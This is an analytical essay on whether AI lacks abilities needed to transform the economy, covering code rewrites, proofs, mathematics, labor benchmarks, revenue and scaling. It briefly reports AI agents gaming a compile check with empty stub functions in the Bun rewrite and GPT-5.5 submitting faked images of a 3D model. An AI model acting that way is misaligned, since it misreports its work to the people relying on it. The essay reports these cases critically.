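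The Bun figures come from *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by its creator, Sumner (2026). The Copilot figures come from *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and Stephen Toub, the engineer in charge, as quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026).

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning. The first attempt to compile the whole program produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They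 then fixed the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

This bears most directly on continual learning. The job required detailed knowledge of one codebase, and the agents had only the code and written guides to learn from. But Sumner did some of the learning for them. When told to get everything to compile, the agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the instructions rather than the code. Patel had compared this way of teaching to writing notes for the next saxophone student and thought it hopeless, but it was good enough for this job.

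The Bun rewrite was less complete than the headline figures suggest. The eleven days covered the work up to the merge into Bun's main codebase, not the release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted in late July that there had been no release for 11 weeks, when the longest recent gap had been six, and that the $165,000 seems to leave out the machines that ran the tests. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists repeated missed release dates and more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, announced the stable version on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner counted 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that it removed. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.

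The Copilot rewrite shipped piece by piece, and Toub's colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. Nobody read all 800,000 lines, according to Jovanović.

Work like these two rewrites would have to become common for AI to reach the revenue threshold of trillions of dollars a year. But the rewrites don't show that firms have saved a year of wages. Sumner says that without AI he would have kept fixing bugs, and Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before agents. Each rewrite produced a better version of an existing program.

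In his February interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that compilers have long written all of the code that machines run, so the share of lines that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. He also saw no flood of new software. Amodei agreed about the share of lines. He described a scale that starts with AI writing 90% of the code, moves through AI doing 90% and then all of today's engineering tasks, and ends with a 90% fall in demand for engineers. The rewrites are well up this scale but nowhere near its end.

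### Proofs for 123 libraries

A formal proof shows that a program can't misbehave in some specified way on any allowed input, and other software checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

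The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the system automatically turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. Claude then wrote the proof, sometimes after repairing the library. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

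To write these proofs, Claude had to represent how the instructions change the state of the machine. That is a transition model, written in explicit symbols, so the case counts against the claim that LLMs can't have a world model in either LeCun's or Marcus's sense. But people supplied the rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees hold only within a model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system, and only for 239 particular ways of calling the libraries. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, had warned a month earlier that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Anthropic avoided much of that difficulty by starting from existing tests.

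Anthropic compares the project with the seL4 operating system kernel, whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash. The economic effect so far is too small to bring any of the three thresholds closer, but the work makes a very expensive kind of checking available to ordinary projects.

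### New mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem asks whether the equations can break down. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the answer in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow, can drive the fluid to infinite speed. If every agent ran the whole time, that was about a hundred years of work for one agent.

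The human role is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a very hard plan but didn't come up with all of it. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao described on his blog. AI also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month.

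The minimum spanning tree result is easier to interpret. The problem is to connect every point in a network using the set of links with the lowest total weight. Since 1995 researchers had known a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices, and no one knew whether a method without them could be as fast. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an equally fast method that makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

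These results are strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only repeat what people have written, since nobody had written these proofs before. They also show that this kind of work doesn't require senses or a body. They have almost no bearing on causal reasoning, which mathematics hardly uses. Theorems bring in little revenue, so the economic value of these results depends on whether the same skill carries over to fields such as AI research, as Patel now expects.

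In the software, verification and mathematics cases, a program or an expert can check the answer. In the February interview, Amodei gave a 90% chance to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one basic doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said skills were already carrying over to these from tasks that are easier to verify. So far, AI has done much worse when people judge its work as a customer or an employer would.

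### Paid projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects come from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. The projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

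When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, Manus, scored 2.5%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. It had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Part of the improvement over earlier systems came from scaffolding, in which a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

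A lack of continual learning is a poor explanation for the failures. Freelancers often start with no inside knowledge of the client, so these projects should suit a system that can't learn on the job. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but this pattern did not hold on the index. Weak spatial understanding and trouble with professional software seem more likely causes, since so many of the projects are visual.

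AI systems are also bad at judging this work. Automated judges calibrated on older models rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model it had made, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. So a firm still needs people to check the work, even where the AI does well. A score of 16% is far from full automation, but the index gives no credit for a product that a freelancer could finish in an hour, and that partial help may be worth a good deal.

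Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work. In February 2026, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it from his job. Epoch then built a larger test, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average.

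*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks. These tasks are closer than the freelance projects to what Patel has in mind, because the models had to gather context as a colleague would. But 11 tasks at one research organization are a small sample, and the marks don't show whether a model failed because it lacked local knowledge or because it was careless. The study is good evidence that AI in late 2026 could not fully automate even desk work, but weak evidence about revenue, since work that meets two thirds of the criteria might save a colleague hours or might be quicker to redo than to fix.

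### Developers with and without AI

The 2025 study that Patel cited against Amodei came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

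This fits the claim about continual learning, because people who know a codebase extremely well can lose the most by handing work to a system that doesn't. But the programmers were using models from early 2025, and most had little practice with the tool.

METR ran a second experiment from August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it helped most.

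The slowdown therefore probably disappeared within a year, even though no system learned permanently from its work. An 18% time saving on programming tasks is useful but falls far short of what the growth threshold requires, which is an economy that doubles every few years. The measurement also predates the agents that rewrote Bun. The experiment will be hard to repeat because programmers now resist working without AI.

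### Revenue and jobs

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn of 2026. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In September the press had widely reported $70 billion, but Axios later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full.

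Two flat months are weak evidence, especially as OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Customers may also have moved to competitors, leaving total AI revenue unchanged. The level of revenue is more informative, since $50 billion is a tenth of a percent of the world's wage bill and a sixtieth of the $3 trillion a year that would meet the revenue threshold. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach the threshold in just under four years. We can't tell from these figures which ability is missing, if any, because slow adoption, low prices and unreliable products would all hold revenue down.

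The employment evidence is more striking but harder to interpret. In November 2026, Axios reported an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a gap equal to about 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

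The timing fits that explanation poorly. April 2023 was one month after the release of GPT-4, when no AI could do a day's office work unaided. Interest rates had risen steeply over the previous year, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before 2020. AI may well have contributed more in the later years, but researchers can't separate its effect from other causes using a national total. They would have to compare similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI, or occupations that differ mainly in how much of their work it can do.

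If AI is a large part of the cause, the pattern is evidence about continual learning. New employees know the least about a firm, so a system with broad skills but no experience of the firm would compete mainly with them, and firms would keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. But firms that are short of money do the same, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. Even if AI caused the whole gap, a loss of 1% of jobs would be a start, but far short of the large-scale change in employment that is the other half of the revenue threshold.

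## How a missing ability can be added

Critics who accept that AI rewrote Bun without learning on the job can still hold that most work needs X and that nobody will supply X soon. To defend the second claim, the non-addability premise, they have to show that scaling, scaffolding and modest research won't supply X within H years. They also have to show this for combinations of the three, since AI companies use them all at once.

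### More computation

Bigger training runs make a model better at predicting text. Developers track this with pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on text the model hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, which means they gave the right next token a probability of about 40% and 47% respectively, on a geometric average.

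Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly improve a system's performance on long tasks. Suppose a job has 50 steps and every step must be right. A system that gets 90% of steps right finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. Someone who tested only the whole job would conclude that the ability was missing at first and reliable two improvements later. Extra running time can have the same effect, as it did when gpt-4.1-mini used voting to complete a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

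This works only if the system is already partly right. The convolutional networks that stayed at chance on same-or-different judgments after a million examples had no partial ability for more training to amplify.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and improved on GPT-4o in both loss and general ability, but it also shows how easily another method can surpass the gains from size. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

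| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 beat GPT-4.5 although they were hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) used this to argue that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

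Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argued that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

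Outside estimates also suggest that algorithms play a large role in AI progress. Epoch AI calculates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26-operation training run two years later with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Critics may well be right that scaling alone won't supply X, since a good deal of recent progress came from new methods, but that wouldn't rule out the other routes.

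Scaling and research are hard to separate in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. Researchers who tested such a design only on a small model would think it hardly worth using. A critic who cites a failed small-scale experiment therefore has weak evidence about how the same idea would perform in a large model.

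Pretraining also seems able to improve further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so its progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. Then the loss began to fall about seven times faster, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. We also don't know how much of the drop came from computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the loss plotted against training computation, which OpenAI hasn't published.

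The companies could also slow down on purpose. Pachocki proposed that they agree on limits for pretraining loss, and Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A long enough delay could make the non-addability premise true even if X were easy to add.

### Software around the model

Scaffolding compensates for particular weaknesses of a fixed model. Tools replace an unreliable ability with an exact one, as when a model runs a program instead of doing arithmetic itself. Memory files carry facts from one session to the next. A sub-agent, which is a fresh copy of the model with an empty context window, can do part of a job and return only the result, so the main copy's window doesn't fill up with details. A sub-agent can also check work without having seen the reasoning behind it, as Bun's reviewers did.

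Compaction, which summarizes a model's context so the model can continue once its context window is full, can lose details that matter later, such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a replacement for compaction in Codex, the company's coding tool. The model keeps running notes, which it doesn't compress again each time a context window fills, and it can search its earlier context windows for anything the notes left out.

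Two setups for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, show how much such details matter. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only Astra's own notes. The setup behind the near-perfect score, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and compacted long conversations. The settings below differ in how much reasoning the model does on the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
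|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum and cut the cost by almost a third. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Even with reasoning set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation. On games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter.

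OpenAI says the changes weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3, and neither harness gives the model any information about the games. So the adapter elicited an ability rather than supplying one. Astra could already work out the rules, but the standard harness discarded most of the model's earlier observations and reasoning.

The model also affected the score. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC Prize launched the test earlier that year. OpenAI lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though the setups for those two models may have differed from Astra's.

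Cost is still a weakness. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The best Astra run cost at least $139 per game, since the benchmark has only 135 games. That is about eight times what a tester was paid for a completed game, and people already do this task well.

Scaffolding has helped less with open-ended work. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, each with a budget of $3,000. They reviewed literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and reviewers rejected the papers. Although the agents had tools and plenty of time, they seem to have lacked the judgment to drop a bad idea, and the software around them didn't supply it.

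Economists and forecasters would like to put such gains in a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Measure how well a model trained with C units of computation does on a benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a tool or a prompting method, and measure again.
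3. Estimate how much computation, C′, a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. The gain is C′/C.

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so on these tests the tools helped as much as increasing the model's training computation more than 20-fold. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

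Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate, a gain of 5 equals about 11 months of algorithmic progress and a gain of 20 about 20 months, on that one benchmark. Many of these enhancements need extra compute at run time. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 but used about ten times as much compute per answer. Picking the best of 100 candidate answers had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test but used 200 times as much compute per answer.

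Davidson and colleagues took these rough figures from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one. The gains are also usually narrow, whereas more training tends to help with everything. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many language benchmarks. The unit is also out of date, because the same amount of computation now produces a much better model than it did in 2023. Calculating Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 would require a model that reaches 99.9% unaided.

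### Training on written reasoning

The best precedent for adding an ability through modest research is reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the written working that a model produces before it answers. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on many problems when a prompt asked them to work step by step. Prompting drew out whatever skill the model already had. Researchers later trained the skill directly, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program scores only the final answers, and training makes the working in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the good reasoning. For example, if rechecking a calculation tends to lead to right answers, the model learns to do it more often.

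OpenAI released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 in April. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning. On that index, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out less than a year earlier. A gain that size would take almost four years at 6 points a year.

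Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. It therefore took a little over two years to get from a prompting trick to a training method that sped up the whole field. A critic who sets H at ten years has to claim that nothing similar will happen for X in a period more than four times as long.

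Patel doubted in late 2025 that this method would go much further. In his December essay, he complained that people were lending the prestige of pretraining, which has a clean and predictable trend, to a method with no well-fitted public trend. He cited Ord's estimate that another improvement the size of a GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the billions of dollars companies spend on expert-written examples to earlier expert systems, in which specialists supplied the knowledge by hand. The index has since risen from 149 for o3 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining also improved over that period, so the rise doesn't refute Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning alone, but it does show that the two methods combined hadn't stalled.

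Catastrophic forgetting is a discouraging precedent because researchers noticed it more than 35 years ago, and the methods that let a model's main weights keep changing still work only on a small scale. Reasoning may have been easier to add because a program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second, and can do so millions of times. It can take months to find out whether a worker has learned a job well, and the result is often a matter of opinion.

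AI companies already have other ideas to try if current methods stall. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten predicts a few months of confusion while they test these ideas, after which progress would resume. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that to building up computing power, which now exists. He seems too confident about how quickly companies would find a new method. A company can test a design quickly only if it has already thought of it, and nearly three decades of work on forgetting had not produced a solution by the time LLMs arrived.

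### Compounding errors

Some critics go further and argue that a route cannot work even in principle. LeCun makes this argument about LLMs, which write one token after another. If each step has a 1% chance of error, and any error spoils the result, the chance of a flawless run over n steps is 0.99^n, or 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. On this argument, an LLM could do long tasks only if its error rate were almost zero.

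The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the system can't notice and correct its errors. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct step, and the system redoes each step the check rejects. About 0.1% of steps still go wrong, and the chance of a flawless run of 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 36%. If the check catches 99 errors in 100, the chance is 90%.

The system may also notice a mistake only later. Suppose it goes off track in 1% of steps and, once off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. In the long run it is on track c/(c + e) of the time, where c is the chance of recovery and e the chance of error. Here that is 0.10/0.11, or about 91%, however long the job lasts, whereas LeCun's formula sets c to zero.

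AI agents do recover from errors in practice. The first attempt to compile the rewritten Bun produced about 16,000 errors, any one of which would have counted as failure under his formula, and the agents then fixed them. A different choice of word also isn't necessarily an error, since a sentence that uses "large" instead of "big" is just as good.

The argument does hold for steps that nobody can undo or check. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, and an agent can't unsend an email to the wrong customer. Recovery is also much harder if the check tends to miss the same errors as the system it is checking. In Continual Learning Bench, agents often kept an early wrong belief even after feedback had contradicted it. LeCun's formula is therefore a reason to expect trouble where mistakes can't be undone or detected, but it gives little support to the claim that long tasks are out of reach.

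### What a transformer can compute

Theorems support another argument in principle. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to say where it ends up after a list of swaps. A person follows the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately passes the whole list through a fixed number of layers, whether there are ten swaps or 10,000.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can solve, given limits on the precision of its arithmetic. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which switches on if enough of its inputs are on. Complexity theorists generally believe that such circuits of any reasonable size can't solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length. If so, training can't teach a transformer to answer it at once for arbitrarily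 long lists.

The limit changes if the model can write out intermediate steps. It can note the ball's position after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. A small transformer with the right weights can do this for a list of any length, using one short line per swap. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

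So a proof that a transformer can't do something "in one pass" has almost no bearing on what a reasoning model or an agent can do. But the positive result shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also assumes that the model makes no mistakes at any step and has room for everything it needs to write. Problems that are hard for every computer remain hard. Byrnes's informal argument about linear algebra resembles the first theorem, and his critics' informal answer, that a model could write itself an explanation, resembles the second.

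### The blind spots in Nim

Nim, a children's game, shows how training can fail to find weights that do exist. Players take turns removing any number of matchsticks from one heap, and in the usual version whoever takes the last one wins. A simple rule identifies the winner. If the heaps are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of ones. The player to move can win by taking two from the heap of 3, which makes every count even.

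Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained agents to play Nim through self-play, in the style of AlphaZero. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) reports that this could work on small boards, but that the agents had blind spots even after heavy training. On larger boards, their predictions came close to random guessing. The right move is known for every position in Nim, so an unclear standard can't explain these failures.

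The rule for winning Nim suggests why self-play fails to teach it. Removing one matchstick can turn a win into a loss, and someone who can see all the heaps but one can't tell who is winning. A network that improves by finding partial clues therefore has nothing to start from. Shallow threshold circuits can easily tell whether a number is odd or even, so a network could represent the rule in principle. But self-play doesn't provide a useful learning signal, and more of it doesn't change that.

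This is good evidence that scaling one training method can fail on a problem with a very short solution. It is weaker evidence against the other routes. An LLM that knows the rule can write a program of a few lines that plays Nim perfectly, and one that can write out its working can count the columns. A critic can fairly object that people discovered the rule and the LLM only read about it. A new game with a hidden arithmetic rule would be a better test. Riis concludes that systems may need methods that capture abstract structure, which is compatible with adding such methods to existing neural networks.

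### Letting AI find the missing piece

Many people in AI companies expect to add the missing ability indirectly, by automating AI research and then having millions of copies of an AI researcher work out how to build a system that learns as people do. In December 2025 Patel compared this to the joke about the trader who loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He argued that human researchers had been looking for the algorithm behind such learning for most of a century, and he didn't see how automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would find it.

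He also thought the companies' own behavior counted against the plan. A model doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides to do AI research, so a company that pays to train it to make them must expect that models will still be bad at learning on the job. The inference is weak, because companies need money for research and models that can make slides bring in revenue now.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that AIs can help add the missing ability without having it, by speeding up ordinary research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, AI that does nearly all the coding and analyzes experiments well might compress the last 5 to 15 years into 1 to 3. A large group of agents could also learn collectively. It could notice that it lacks a skill, build practice tasks and retrain its members, using tens of thousands of copies to make up for slow learning. The commenter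 conceded that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, which nobody can practice a thousand times.

The commenter's figures amount to a speed-up of about five. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt that shows how demanding this is:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

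With computing power fixed, a fivefold speed-up takes 5^(1/0.55), or about 19 times as much effective research labor. If computing power doubles, it takes about 11 times as much. Copies of an AI could supply that labor, provided they do a researcher's work. The formula assumes that enough labor can make up for scarce computing power, which makes the speed-up easier to reach. If researchers and computers can't replace each other so easily, experiments will limit the speed-up.

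There is some evidence of a smaller speed-up. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below 50% once growth in research computing power is counted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that both organizations are very uncertain about how to interpret it.

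The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The second speedup may have happened just because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, much of what looks like AI doing research is one good idea spreading from one company to another.

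A researcher doesn't need an ability to discover how to give it to a machine, so Patel's objection works only if research itself depends on X. Research may depend on continual learning. Human researchers spend years developing a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and the six-day research agents failed to judge this well. But much of what researchers learn ends up in papers, code and lab records, which the next agent can read. GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas for the minimum spanning tree algorithm without any change to its weights.

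That mathematical success later helped change Patel's mind. A new learning method is harder to find than a proof in one respect, because nobody can confirm that it works by checking each line. Someone has to train a model with it, let the model practice, and see whether it improves, as EBR-bench does on a small scale. AI researchers can run such tests by themselves, but each test takes time and expensive computing power, so progress would depend on how many they can afford.

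## How earlier claims about missing abilities turned out

Since the 1960s, people have named abilities that computers lack, and many also said what it would take to supply them. Those statements were forecasts, so we can check how they turned out, as long as we judge them by what the critics actually claimed.

### Chess, perceptrons and pronouns

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them. Progress on the other two, which included chess, would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. People often remember Dreyfus for a weaker claim, that computers would never play good chess, which he denied having made.

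In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It was an ordinary digital computer with special chips, and it combined rules that chess experts had helped to write with a search through some 200 million positions a second. So Dreyfus was wrong about what chess requires. He had also argued that human skill doesn't consist of following explicit rules. That view has held up well, because AI researchers have largely given up hand-written rules in favor of neural networks, and by 2007 he was saying that he had won the argument.

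In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights, can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece unless its units take in more and more of the picture as the picture grows. The proof still holds. They also guessed that extending the design to several layers would be "sterile", and asked other researchers to confirm or reject this. That guess was wrong. In 1986 an efficient method of training networks with several layers became widely known, and it led to today's AI.

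In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, the Winograd schema. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the reader has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque thought a system that answered such questions well would be doing something we would call thinking in a person. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58%, not much better than guessing. By 2019 language models were getting about 90%.

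Other researchers then built a larger set of schemas and removed those that could be solved from word associations. The best models of 2019 scored between 59% and 79% on it, while people scored 94%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Gary Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis were among those who accepted that AI had beaten the original challenge but denied that this showed common sense.

### Marcus's lists and Alexander's retests

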